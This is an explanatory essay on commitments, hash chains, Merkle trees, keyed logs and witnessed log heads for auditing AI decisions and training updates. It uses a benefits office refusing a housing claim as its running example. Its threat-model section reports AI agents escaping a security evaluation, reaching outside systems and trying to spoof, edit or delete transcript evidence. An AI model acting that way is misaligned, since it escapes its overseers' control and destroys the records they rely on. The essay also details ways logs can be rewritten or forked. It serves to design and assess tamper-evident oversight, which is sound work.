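# Cryptographic commitment and replayable audit logs for AI outputs and learning updates: what they prove and what they cannot

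## Who keeps the record, who checks it, and what can go wrong

A cryptographic commitment is a short published string that fixes a longer piece of data without revealing it. An organisation that runs an AI model can commit to its records of what the model received, what it answered, and how training changed it. A replayable audit log adds enough detail to each record (the exact input, model version, settings and random numbers) for someone else to rerun the work and compare the results. Together, these let outsiders check that the organisation has not changed its records since committing to them and, up to a point, that the records describe what the model actually did. The methods come from older work on dating documents and protecting computer logs. A log that has not been altered can still be incomplete, or may have been false when it was written.

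### A refusal on 3 March

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to answer about a thousand housing supplement claims a day. Each evening caseworkers review some of the answers and correct those they think are wrong, and overnight the office updates the model using the corrections. On 3 March the model refuses claim 4417. The claimant appeals on 3 September, after the office has updated the model 184 times. Unless somebody kept a copy, the model that refused her no longer exists, and all that remains is the office's own account of that day, stored on its own computers.

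The office is the operator, the organisation that runs the model and is under audit. Its logging software is the recorder, which writes events into the log. The operator controls the recorder here, as is often the case. The appeal tribunal appoints an auditor, who checks the log and reruns parts of the recorded work. The grader is a program that compares the model's answers with the caseworkers' corrections and records a pass, a fail, or an abstention when it cannot decide. Its verdicts guide the nightly update. The literature uses "verifier" for both the auditor and the grader. Abdullah (2026), in *MathLedger*, means the program that passes or fails a model's reasoning, while Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, mean a person or machine permitted to read some of a log.

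The claimant wants to know whether the reason now on file is the one the office had in March, and whether the model used the facts she submitted. The operator wants to show that it changed nothing after she appealed, preferably without disclosing other people's files or its model. The auditor wants evidence that doesn't depend on trusting the operator. The people responsible for the recorder and the grader, which are both software, will want to show that the log is complete and that the verdicts followed the rules.

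The 184 updates matter because each one changes the model's weights, the numbers it combines with an input by a fixed recipe to calculate an output. Large models have billions of weights, but suppose the office's model has only two. It multiplies years of residence by 0.8, subtracts 0.5 times the monthly income in thousands, and refuses any claim that comes out below zero. A claimant with one year of residence and an income of 1,700 scores 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05 and is refused. A weight update is a small change to these numbers, which a training program works out from examples and the verdicts on them. If that night's corrections lower the 0.5 to 0.45, the same claimant scores 0.8 − 0.765 = 0.035 the next morning and her claim is approved. Running her claim through the September model therefore doesn't show how the model decided it in March. The auditor needs the weights of 3 March and, if the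 dispute is about how the model came to have them, the updates that produced them.

Abdullah writes an update of this kind as πₜ₊₁ = πₜ ⊕ ηₜ · Φ(V(eₜ), πₜ). Here πₜ is the model's current policy, V(eₜ) is the grader's verdict on event eₜ (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail, ⊥ for an abstention), Φ turns that verdict into an adjustment, ηₜ sets the size of the step, and ⊕ applies it. Because the update is computed from the verdict, a mistaken verdict directly affects the next version of the model.

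### Hashes, commitments and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes data of any length and returns a fixed-length string, called the digest, that serves as a fingerprint of the data. Merkle's 1979 Stanford thesis, *Secrecy, Authentication, and Public Key Systems*, set out the requirements. The function must be easy to compute, nobody should be able to work back from the digest to the input, and nobody should be able to find a second input with the same digest as a given one. Such second inputs exist because there are more possible documents than digests, but with the 100-bit digests in Merkle's examples, a forger would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ candidates to match a particular digest.

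An operator's records need a stronger guarantee than Merkle's last requirement, which protects against a forger who starts from an existing document. The benefits office writes its own documents, so it could prepare two versions of a refusal with the same digest, publish that digest, and decide at the appeal which version to produce. Collision resistance rules this out because it means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. Being free to choose both inputs greatly reduces the number of attempts needed, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. Finding a collision in a 100-bit digest takes roughly 2⁵⁰ attempts. SHA-256, a common choice today, has 256-bit digests and would require about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible.

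*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) explains why timestamping needs a hash function whose collisions are hard to find. Someone who signs a message has every reason to follow the instructions, but a dishonest user of a timestamping service might profit from choosing a function with easy collisions. The office should therefore use a public standard function, not one of its own design. If someone later breaks the hash function behind a payment system, old payments stay valid, but old timestamps that relied on a broken function all become suspect. The paper proposes timestamping the old certificates again with a newer function before the old one is broken.

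A commitment is a published value that locks in data its author can reveal later. It needs to be binding, meaning the author cannot later reveal different data that matches it, and hiding, meaning nobody learns the data before the author reveals it. A plain digest is binding if the hash function is collision-resistant. If the office publishes the digest of its refusal on 3 March, it cannot produce a different document with the same digest in September.

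A plain digest does not hide a record that can be guessed. Suppose the office publishes the hash of the single word "refused". A curious neighbour can hash "granted", "refused" and "referred" and see which one matches. Adding a claim number and a date helps only a little, because 100,000 claim numbers, 365 dates and three answers make about 110 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can try in minutes. Haber and Stornetta's claim that sending only the hash solves the privacy problem seems right for an inventor's notes, which nobody could guess, but it does not hold for a one-word decision. Encrypting the stored file does not help if the digest of the unencrypted text is public.

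To fix this, the office puts a salt, a long random string r, in front of the answer before hashing. The commitment is then c = H(r ‖ "refused"), where H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The office publishes c and keeps r secret. To open the commitment, it gives the auditor r and the answer, and the auditor recomputes c. With a 256-bit salt, a guesser faces 2²⁵⁶ possible salts for each candidate answer. The commitment stays binding because, with a fixed-length salt, opening it to "granted" would require a second input with the same digest, which is a collision. Hiding also depends on the assumption that nobody can predict anything about a digest without running the function on the whole input. Garfinkel (2020), in *The Tricky Cryptographic Hash Function*, calls this pseudo-randomness.

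Each record needs its own salt, or opening one claimant's record would expose all the others. The office also has to keep the salts safe. Nobody can open a commitment without its salt, and an auditor can't tell whether the office has lost a salt or is withholding it.

A digital signature ties a digest to its author. Only the office's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the office publishes. Merkle points out that if a sender and receiver share one secret key instead, either could have written a message, so a judge cannot settle a dispute over which of them did. Once the office has signed its March digest, it cannot later disown it. But a signature does not establish a date, because the office could sign a letter on 3 September and date it 3 March.

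### From timestamps to audit logs

Haber and Stornetta studied how to date digital documents reliably. Their model was the laboratory notebook, whose sewn and numbered pages make a late insertion hard to hide. In their first scheme, a timestamping service puts data from earlier requests into each new certificate, so a forger would have to fit a document into a sequence that other customers already hold. Their second scheme needs no central service. The document's digest seeds a random draw of k other customers, all of whom must sign. If a fraction ε of the customers would cheat, a forger expects to try ε⁻ᵏ digests before the draw selects only cheats, which is about a trillion digests when half the customers would cheat and 40 must sign.

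They also proposed a scheme very close to what the benefits office needs, in which a company adds the digest of every document it creates to a daily log and has only the log timestamped each evening. The scheme works best for documents they called "tamper-unpredictable". On 3 March the office cannot know which of the day's thousand answers will end up before a tribunal, and by the time it knows, the log has already been timestamped. This is a good argument, but it covers only motives that arise later. If the office has a standing reason to misstate its refusals, such as a quota, it will record false reasons that same day, and they will be timestamped with everything else.

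Merkle's thesis described hash trees as a way to authenticate many items with one short value. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) applied them to timestamping to reduce the work of storing and checking certificates. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* described a collusion attack on the 1991 design and stressed that a protocol can fail even when its underlying algorithms are secure. For an AI log, who holds which piece of the record therefore matters as much as the choice of hash function.

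In 1998, and again in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), Schneier and Kelsey described a method for protecting logs on a machine that an attacker might capture, such as an electronic wallet. After each entry, the machine replaces its secret key with a hash of that key and destroys the old one, so an intruder who takes over after entry 500 has no key to forge entry 499. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that the attacker controls whatever the machine writes after capture, and that cryptography cannot prevent deletion. It can only expose deletion, and only once the machine is back in contact with a trusted one. Kelsey later wrote that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in a message that Travis H. passed on to a mailing list in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006).

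That condition suits an honest operator guarding against intruders better than an operator under audit. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* drops it. The paper treats the logger as untrusted from the first entry and relies on auditors, at least one of them incorruptible, who repeatedly demand proof that the log is consistent with its earlier versions. It still assumes that clients behave correctly while submitting events. At the benefits office, the operator owns both the server that submits the events and the log that receives them, so the trusted client and the untrusted logger belong to the same organisation.

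### The threat model

A threat model lists what a dishonest party might do and what the defence assumes. The dishonest party could be the office's management, a single employee, an intruder, or the AI system itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) starts from an incident involving AI systems, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a security evaluation and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, documented attempts by the agents to spoof, edit or delete transcript evidence. The table separates acts that tamper with an existing record, such as editing and deleting, from acts that enter a false record from the start, such as spoofing.

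| Act | At the benefits office | What an auditor needs to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| **After the event** | | |
| Altering | In September, staff rewrite the reason for refusing claim 4417 | The digest published in March |
| Deleting | Staff remove the entry | A later digest that covers the missing entry |
| Reordering | Staff move a correction to after the nightly update, to excuse ignoring it | Digests that fix the sequence of entries |
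| Backdating | A letter written in September carries a March date | A March digest of the log in outside hands |
| Equivocating | The tribunal receives one version of the log, the ministry another | Recipients who compare their digests |
| **At or before recording** | | |
| Omitting an event | A copy of the model with no recorder attached handles some claims | A count of claims from a source outside the office |
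| Writing a false entry | The log gives an income the claimant never declared | Her own copy of the form, or another witness |
| Choosing convenient randomness | Staff run the claim many times and log the run that refuses it | Random numbers that the office could not choose |
| Recording a wrong verdict | The grader passes a refusal that a caseworker overturned | An independent check of the grader |

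The cryptography works directly against the first five acts. Each makes the log conflict with a digest that someone else already holds, and the auditor finds the conflict by recomputing the digest. This works only if the digest left the office before the tampering and somebody checks the log against it. Crosby and Wallach insist on the second condition because a logger who knows that nobody will audit an entry can tamper with it undetected.

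Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a logging system for AI agents by editing, deleting, reordering and forking the logs of synthetic workloads. Their full design detected every attempt without a false alarm. Collision resistance implies this result, so the test is mainly evidence that the code works as the theory predicts. They explicitly do not aim to guarantee completeness, the property that every event reaches the log.

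The last four acts happen before the digest is computed or at the same time, so every later check against the digest succeeds. Brömme describes the simplest case, in which a compromised logging system suppresses the real message and commits to a harmless substitute. Rerunning the work exposes some false entries, such as an output that the recorded input and weights do not produce, but it does not expose an input that was already false when it was recorded.

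An office that reruns a model until it gets the answer it wants is harder to catch, because every entry in its log can be true. Many models use random numbers to compose an answer, and a starting number called the seed determines which ones. Suppose the model would grant claim 4417 in nine runs out of ten. An office that wants a refusal can run the claim under 50 different seeds, with about a 99.5 per cent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). It can then log one refusing run with its real seed and leave out the other 49. An auditor who replays the logged run will get the same refusal.

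Abdullah's system is built around verdicts but does not guarantee that they are correct. Its threat model assumes an honest but fallible operator and excludes a maliciously designed grader. If the office's grader passes the refusal of claim 4417 although a caseworker has overturned it, the log will hold an authentic record of that pass, and the night's update will push the model towards refusing similar claims.

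## Hash chains and Merkle trees as evidence of change

To catch an edited record, an auditor needs a digest that depends on every record in the log. A hash chain produces one by hashing each record together with the previous record's digest. A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes the resulting digests in pairs until one remains. In both, changing any record changes the final digest, but the tree allows far shorter proofs about single records.

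### A hash chain over eight events

Suppose the benefits office's log for 3 March holds only eight events.

| i | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | The office loads the model with the weights 0.8 and 0.5 |
| 2 | Claim 4417 arrives: one year of residence, monthly income 1,700 |
| 3 | The model refuses claim 4417; reason: income too high |
| 4 | Claim 4418 arrives: two years of residence, monthly income 3,300 |
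| 5 | The model refuses claim 4418; reason: income too high |
| 6 | A caseworker changes the answer on claim 4418 to a grant |
| 7 | The grader records a fail for the model's answer on claim 4418 |
| 8 | The nightly update lowers the weight 0.5 to 0.45 |

The recorder computes a digest for each event as it happens:

hᵢ = H(i ‖ eventᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here eventᵢ is the text of the record, or a salted commitment to it if the office wants to keep the text private. The first event has no predecessor, so h₀ is an agreed constant such as 32 zero bytes. The digest h₃ covers event 3 and h₂, which covers event 2 and h₁, and so on. The last digest, h₈, is called the log head and therefore depends on all eight events and their order.

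In September, the office's staff want to change the reason in event 3 to "form incomplete". The auditor's findings depend on how much of the chain the staff rewrite.

| What the staff change | What the auditor finds on recomputing the chain |
|---|---|
| Event 3 | Event 3 does not match the stored h₃ |
| Event 3 and h₃ | Event 3 matches, but h₄ does not, because the old h₃ went into it |
| Event 3 and all digests from h₃ to h₈ | Every entry matches, but the head differs from the one computed in March |

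In the last case, the auditor can tell from the head that something has changed, but not what. If the auditor had also kept h₂ and h₃, h₂ would still match and h₃ would not, which points to event 3.

### Why a matching head rules out an edit

Suppose the auditor holds the true h₈ from March, and the office produces a list of events whose chain also ends in h₈. If the inputs to the last hash differ between the two chains, the office has found two inputs with the same digest, which collision resistance rules out. If the inputs are identical, and the bytes can be read in only one way, then the two lists have the same last event, number of events and h₇. The same comparison then applies to h₇, and so on back to the start, so either the lists are identical or the office has found a collision.

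The argument holds only if the hash function is collision-resistant, the encoding is unambiguous, and the auditor has the true head, h₈. If nobody outside the office kept h₈, the staff need no cryptographic skill to rewrite event 3, recompute every later digest, and hand over a chain with no mismatches.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a logging library for AI-assisted work that relies on a hash chain alone. In 2,000 random trials, Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted or inserted events, and the check flagged every change. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the entire chain, and leaves the remedy, an outside copy of the head, to future work. With two events per claim, the benefits office would add about 370,000 events between March and September. At the 39 microseconds per event that Nakrani measured on a log of 100,000 events, the office could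 rebuild all of them in about 14 seconds.

The trials may also have missed a simpler attack, deleting the last event. The shortened chain is still valid, so an auditor can notice the loss only by knowing the original head or the number of events. Nakrani reports that the check caught all 500 deletions but does not give their positions, so it is unclear whether any trial tested this.

Microsoft's *Merkle Chain for Audit Tamper Evidence* records a decision to protect a toolkit's audit entries with the same construction, a SHA-256 hash chain, after rejecting blockchain designs as too complex and slow. Despite the name, the design is not a Merkle tree. One stated aim is to let people verify the log offline, without access to the original system. They could detect a full rewrite only if they had obtained the chain's head before it happened.

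### Records that can be read in two ways

The second premise, an unambiguous encoding, is easy to break by accident. Suppose the recorder writes event 2 by joining the claim number to the income with nothing between them. Claim 4417 with an income of 1,700 becomes "44171700", and so does claim 441 with an income of 71,700. Both records have the same hash, so the office could later choose either reading without finding a collision. Giving every field a fixed length, or writing each field's length in front of it, removes the ambiguity.

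Common file formats have subtler versions of the problem. JSON, a text format that many logs use, stores data as named fields. If a record contains the field "decision" twice, once with "granted" and once with "refused", some programs keep the first value and others the last. An auditor's software should reject such a record, because two programs can read different decisions from it even when its digest matches.

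A hash check can also raise a false alarm when a record hasn't changed. JSON allows the same fields in any order and the same number in several forms, so an honest office that moves its log to a new database may end up with different bytes, and therefore a different hash, for the same record. A dishonest office can then blame a real mismatch on formatting. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this in their Agent Flight Recorder, a logging system for AI agents, by using deterministic CBOR, a binary format whose rules fix the order of the fields and the encoding of numbers.

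### A Merkle tree over the same events

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies a Merkle tree for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The log hashes each event into a leaf digest Lᵢ = H(0 ‖ eventᵢ). It then combines each pair of neighbouring digests into H(1 ‖ left ‖ right), and repeats this step until only the root remains. The prefix is a single byte, 0 for leaves and 1 for inner nodes.

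| Level | Digests for the eight events |
|---|---|
| Leaves | L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄, L₅, L₆, L₇, L₈ |
| Pairs | N₁₂, N₃₄, N₅₆, N₇₈ |
| Halves | N₁₋₄ = H(1 ‖ N₁₂ ‖ N₃₄), N₅₋₈ = H(1 ‖ N₅₆ ‖ N₇₈) |
| Root | R₈ = H(1 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₋₈) |

An inclusion proof shows that one event is in the log without revealing the others. To prove that the refusal of claim 4417 is event 3 of 8, the office supplies the record and the digests L₄, N₁₂ and N₅₋₈. The auditor hashes the record to get L₃, hashes L₃ with L₄ to get N₃₄, hashes N₁₂ with N₃₄ to get N₁₋₄, and hashes N₁₋₄ with N₅₋₈ to get the root. If this root equals the R₈ that the auditor already holds, the record is the one the office committed to as event 3. A different record could pass this check only if there were a hash collision along the path.

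Each doubling of the log adds only one digest to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million events needs 20 digests, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. With a hash chain, however, the office must supply h₂ and everything from event 4 onwards to connect event 3 to h₈. Crosby and Wallach compared the two on a log of 80 million events. A chain would need an average of 40 million digests, about 800 megabytes, to prove that a randomly chosen event is present, while their tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

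The claimant can therefore check her own refusal on a phone. But the proof includes L₄, the digest of somebody else's claim. If that record has no salt, she could guess its contents by trying likely incomes, as the neighbour did with the one-word decision.

### Showing that an old log is the start of a new one

An inclusion proof ties an event to one root but does not show that two roots belong to the same history. In March the office could prove that event 3 records the reason "income too high", and in September it could prove against a new root that event 3 records "form incomplete", and both proofs would pass. The auditor also needs a consistency proof, which shows that the events behind the old root are the first events behind the new one.

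Suppose the auditor received a root R₆ after the caseworker's correction, when the log held six events, and R₈ after the nightly update. The office supplies N₁₋₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈. The auditor makes two calculations:

R₆ = H(1 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ N₅₆)

R₈ = H(1 ‖ N₁₋₄ ‖ H(1 ‖ N₅₆ ‖ N₇₈))

If both results match the roots the auditor holds, the first six events are the same in both logs, because the same N₁₋₄ and N₅₆ went into both calculations. If the staff had changed event 3 in between, no single value of N₁₋₄ could have produced both roots. The auditor needs no records for this check. Laurie and colleagues show that the proof contains at most one more digest than the number of levels in the tree, or 21 digests for a million events.

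Crosby and Wallach define tamper evidence using the two proofs together. If a valid consistency proof connects two commitments, and each commitment has a valid inclusion proof for event i, then both inclusion proofs must give the same event i. Their "history tree" is essentially the tree above with a different rule for logs whose length is not a power of two. Once a part of the tree is full, its digest never changes, so the logger can store and reuse it. Their prototype added 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 when the digital signatures were computed elsewhere.

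They also found a way to prove that a search result is complete. The office could flag each refusal as it enters the log. Each inner node would carry the flag if either of its children did, and the digests would include the flags. An auditor who asks for all refusals then receives a tree in which every omitted branch has an unflagged digest at its top, so the office cannot drop a flagged refusal from the list. But the office submits and flags the events itself, so refusals that it never logged, or logged without the flag, would still be missing.

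### Two lists with the same root

A secure hash function does not help if the rules for building the tree give two different lists the same root. Bitcoin had two such flaws in the trees that summarise each block of payments.

The first concerns lists whose length is not a power of two. When a level of Bitcoin's tree has an odd number of digests, the software pairs the last one with a copy of itself. As Voight (2012) explained in *Full Disclosure*, the lists [a, b, c] and [a, b, c, c] therefore have the same root, as do a list of six items and the same list with its last two repeated. An attacker could take a valid block, repeat a payment in it, and send the altered block to another computer on the network. The recipient would reject the block for spending the same money twice, store its hash as bad, and then refuse the genuine block, which had the same hash. The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2012-2459.

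If the benefits office had used Bitcoin's rule and stopped its log after event 7, the grader's fail on claim 4418, it could later present an identical eighth event and the root would still match. By counting the fail twice, the office could justify a larger weight update than one fail allows. It could not invent a verdict because, as Voight notes, the flaw only allows items to be repeated. The tree in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* makes no copies. With seven events, it moves L₇ up a level by itself and pairs it with N₅₆.

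The second mistake in Bitcoin's design was to hash leaves and inner nodes the same way. Without the 0 and 1 in front, N₃₄ would be the hash of the 64 bytes L₃ ‖ L₄, and a single record made of those 64 bytes would have the same digest. A log of four such records would then have the same root as the office's log of eight events. An auditor would notice that these records are gibberish in a log of readable text, but not in a log of salted commitments, where every record looks like gibberish and the office could claim to have lost the salts.

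*Weaknesses in Bitcoin’s Merkle Root Construction* (2019) estimates how much work an attacker would need to exploit this. A light client is a wallet program that checks inclusion proofs without downloading whole blocks, much as the claimant would check her refusal. Convincing one that a fake payment was in a block would take about 2⁸¹ attempts, plus another 2⁴⁰ to set up the funds. That is a lot of computation, but far less than the 2¹²⁸ attempts needed to find a collision in the hash function.

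Bitcoin's developers fixed the first mistake by rejecting blocks with repeated payments but left the tree rule unchanged, so the network still depended on checks around the tree. In 2016 they removed a check that looked redundant, which allowed an attack through the second mistake until the following year. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* lists another variant that developers found and fixed in 2023. A new log can avoid both mistakes by marking leaves and inner nodes differently and by never copying a leaf. Publishing the number of events with each root adds another safeguard, since the lists that could be confused in these examples differ in length.

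### Tests of the Agent Flight Recorder

The Agent Flight Recorder combines a hash chain with Merkle trees. For each action an AI agent takes, it records eight kinds of information, including what the model proposed, which rules and people approved it, what ran, and what changed. It deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning. It stores the content separately, encrypted if the operator wishes, and keeps a short record containing the content's digest, a sequence number and the previous record's digest. In the tests, it built a Merkle tree from every 100 records and hashed each tree's root together with the previous batch's combined hash.

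When the number of leaves is not a power of two, the system fills out the tree by copying the last leaf. A batch of 100 records therefore has the same root as a longer list that repeats records at the end. An auditor who reads the whole batch can detect the repeats, because a repeated record has a repeated sequence number and the wrong predecessor. Sequence numbers do not help an auditor who only recomputes a path to the root, and the published procedure for verifying a single event does not check them. The harm seems small, since such an auditor could be misled about the number of events but not about their contents.

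The paper also mentions no marking that separates leaves from inner nodes. The record format probably prevents anyone from passing off an inner node as a record. Each record contains two 32-byte digests and several other fields, so it is longer than 64 bytes, and an auditor's program that checks the format would reject an inner node.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 synthetic events at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. They repeated this after switching on each successive layer of protection.

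| Tampering | No chain | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain missed edits and deletions of the last event. Each record in this system stores its predecessor's digest but not its own, so no stored digest covers the final record until another record follows it. The trees catch these changes because the system stores the leaf digests when it completes a batch.

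The paper doesn't specify whether the simulated attacker recomputed later digests, but judging by the scores, it probably did not. With only the chain switched on, no digest existed outside the log, so an attacker who recomputed everything after an edit would have escaped detection at all ten positions. The attacker in these tests resembles an intruder who can change a file but does not know how the log works. The benefits office runs the recorder, so it could rebuild the chain, the trees and the stored leaf digests together. A perfect score for the chain and trees is therefore no evidence that they would detect tampering by the office. To detect it, the roots must be kept where the office cannot change them, as they were in the full configuration, which also detected forked logs.

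The full system needs little computing time or storage, at about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals, not additions as the abstract describes them, and plain logging took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes. One event in a hundred took much longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because the system then built a tree and signed a message containing its root. At 2,000 events a day, the benefits office would need about a tenth of a second of computing time for typical events, a little over half a second for the slow ones, and about one megabyte of storage.

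### What evolving keys protect after a break-in

Some logs, such as those on a machine that is rarely online, must go for a while without an outside copy of the head. An intruder who takes over the machine can recompute a plain hash chain, so the chain offers no protection. Such a log needs what Bellare and Yee called forward integrity, which means that an intruder who breaks in today cannot change yesterday's entries without being detected.

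Schneier and Kelsey add a secret key to the hash chain. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine share a starting key A₀. For each entry j, the logging machine computes the chain digest Yⱼ and a tag Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ). A MAC, or message authentication code, is a short value that only someone with the key can compute. The logging machine then replaces the key with Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ Aⱼ) and erases the old one. The trusted machine can derive every key from A₀ and check every tag.

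Suppose an intruder breaks into the benefits office's logging machine just after event 5 and finds A₆. The intruder cannot change event 3, because that would require new tags for events 3, 4 and 5, and the keys for those tags no longer exist. Nor can the intruder cut the log back to event 3 and continue from there, because the next entry would need a tag made with A₄. But the intruder can write anything as event 6 and give it a valid tag, including a caseworker's decision that no caseworker made.

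An intruder who breaks in after the machine has written event 5 but before it has replaced the key gets A₅ and can rewrite event 5 as well. An intruder could also cut off the end of a log and claim that logging had stopped early. To prevent this, Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry and then erase its last key, so that nobody who breaks in later can produce a valid ending at an earlier point.

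As with any shared secret key, anyone who can check the tags can also forge them, so the office can't give A₀ to the claimant's lawyer. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates writing a log from verifying it, so the public can check entries.

Neither version protects against an operator who never erased the keys. Schneier and Kelsey mention a computer whose owner wants to "rewrite history" as a possible use, but their method assumes that the machine destroys each old key. The benefits office controls its own machine, so it could copy A₀ on the morning of 3 March, keep it until the appeal, then derive all the keys again and rebuild the log with a new event 3 and valid tags throughout. The trusted machine would detect the change only if it had already received the original log or one of its digests.

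## Publishing the log head to fix dates and expose conflicting copies

If the root R₈ is kept only on the benefits office's computers, staff can rebuild the log of 3 March and replace the root to match. Anchoring prevents this by putting the root somewhere the office cannot change it. The office could send it to the tribunal, ask a timestamping service to sign it, submit it to a public log, or store it on a blockchain. The root is 32 bytes long and, if the records are salted, reveals nothing about the claims.

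### What an anchored root proves about time

An anchored root sets the latest possible date for the records it covers. If the tribunal received R₈ at 8 p.m. on 3 March, the office had fixed its record of all eight events by then. It may have written the reason for refusing claim 4417 at 9 a.m. that day, or changed it at 7:55 p.m. Anchoring more often narrows this window, but the office decides when to anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that someone must watch for missing anchors to catch a deliberate delay.

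To prove an earliest possible date, the office would need to put something in the log that nobody could have known before then, such as that day's lottery numbers. This would show that the office finished the log after the draw, although it could have written most of the entries long before.

Anchors also don't reliably show the order of events. Brömme notes that the order of two anchors on a blockchain may depend on fees, batching and network delays, so the log needs its own sequence numbers.

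A genuine date does not prove that a record is true or that it is the only one. The office can write a second log that gives a different reason and publish its head too.

### One log for the ministry and another for the claimant

Equivocation means showing different, internally consistent versions of a log to different parties. Suppose the ministry that regulates the office objects to refusals over incomplete forms, because staff are supposed to ask for the missing papers. Suppose also that the claimant has payslips that would disprove "income too high". The office would then want to show the ministry a log that gives "income too high" as the reason for refusal, and show the claimant a log that gives an incomplete form as the reason.

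| | Ministry's log | Claimant's log |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in event 3 | Income too high | Form incomplete |
| Signed root after eight events | R₈ | R₈′ |
| Inclusion proof for event 3 | Passes against R₈ | Passes against R₈′ |
| Consistency proofs for later roots | Pass | Pass |

Neither recipient can find anything wrong by checking only their own copy. If they compare roots, they will see that the office signed two different roots for a log of eight events, which proves that it kept two logs but not which reason it actually gave in March. The office can't merge the two logs afterwards, because no later root can be consistent with both R₈ and R₈′, so comparing roots after a year would still expose the fork.

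The office need not plan this in March. If the claimant received no root at the time, staff can write her version in September and backdate it to 3 March. The root that the ministry received in March protects her only if she can see it.

### Certificate Transparency and the failure of gossip

Certificate Transparency is the best-known system for dealing with this problem. A certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a website, and a dishonest or hacked authority could vouch for a thief's copy of a bank's site. Authorities therefore submit certificates to public logs, which regularly sign their heads and supply consistency proofs between those heads. Monitors, programs that read the whole log, look for certificates that a site's owner never requested.

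A log could still show one tree to the monitors and another to a browser. The original design relied on gossip, in which browsers would share the tree heads they had received. According to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023), no browser ever seems to have implemented gossip, and browsers have no obvious way to find each other. Browsers also don't usually check the tree. To avoid delaying new certificates, a log returns a signed promise to add the certificate, within 24 hours under Chrome's rules, and the browser checks only that promise. A dishonest authority and two dishonest logs could together make a browser accept a certificate that no monitor ever sees.

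Asking the log for an inclusion proof would reveal which site the user is visiting. Chrome instead takes a small sample of the promises it receives and checks whether Google has seen those certificates in the logs. In *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (2024), Chris Thompson told Lehmkuhl that most users would make few or no such checks, and that under the default setting a browser can never send more than three reports. Across all Chrome users, these checks may well expose a log operator who cheats often, but they are much less likely to catch one who cheats a single person once, as the claimant fears.

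### Witnesses who countersign the head

Newer logs use witnesses instead of gossip. A witness is an outside party that countersigns a log's head after checking that the head extends the last one the witness signed for that log. Suppose a witness has signed R₆. To get R₈ signed, the office sends the consistency proof N₁₋₄, N₅₆ and N₇₈. The office has no valid proof for R₈′, the head of the copy with a different event 3, so an honest witness refuses to sign it. The claimant's software accepts only heads with enough witness signatures.

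Witnessing a log takes little work. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added witnesses to a small directory of encryption keys by changing about 50 lines of code, and a witness has to store only the latest head of each log. Under the specification *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness's signature on a head normally means that, at a stated time, this was the largest consistent head the witness had seen. If nobody checked that time, a log could hide recent entries by serving an old head, and Valsorda's first version did not check it.

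If the claimant's software requires k signatures from n witnesses, two conflicting heads need 2k signatures between them, so at least 2k − n witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness never does. If two of three signatures are required, at least one witness has to cheat for both heads to be accepted. If only three of ten are required, the office can show one log to three witnesses and another log to three others without any of them cheating. For that policy, Valsorda recommends giving monitors signatures from at least eight of the ten operators, since any group of eight shares at least one member with any group of three.

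If a log needs signatures from two of three witnesses, one dishonest witness is enough to get conflicting versions signed, provided the two honest witnesses see different ones. Valsorda's claim that users are safe unless a quorum of witnesses colludes with the log is therefore too optimistic for this rule. The keyserver has this weakness. Its three witnesses belong to Google's TrustFabric team, the VPN company Mullvad, and Geomys, Valsorda's own organisation, which also runs the keyserver. Geomys could sign both versions and show a different one to each of the other witnesses. This hardly matters in a demonstration, but the claimant should not count a witness that the benefits office runs.

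Witnesses don't read the entries. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* gives the example of a log of device software, where a witness cannot tell whether the software is legitimate. Somebody else has to check the contents, and for claim 4417 the obvious person is the claimant. The office could send her the refusal letter together with the logged record, its salt, an inclusion proof and a countersigned head. She could then check that the logged reason matches the letter, and she would still have the evidence in September.

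### Standards and deployment in 2026

Logging is now routine for web certificates. DigiCert (2026) told its customers that Chrome's rules required certificate authorities to log all web certificates by 15 June 2026. The logs are moving from the original standard, RFC 6962, to the Static CT API, which serves the tree as ordinary files. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) wrote that the certificate authority Let's Encrypt planned to shut down its last RFC 6962 logs on 28 February 2026. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs* now describes static logs as its current ones. In *Discussion*, DeBlasio (2025) proposed on behalf of the Chrome team that certificates should no longer need a promise from an RFC 6962 log. In *static-ct-api v1.1.0*, Ayer (2026) announced a new version of the static standard in March.

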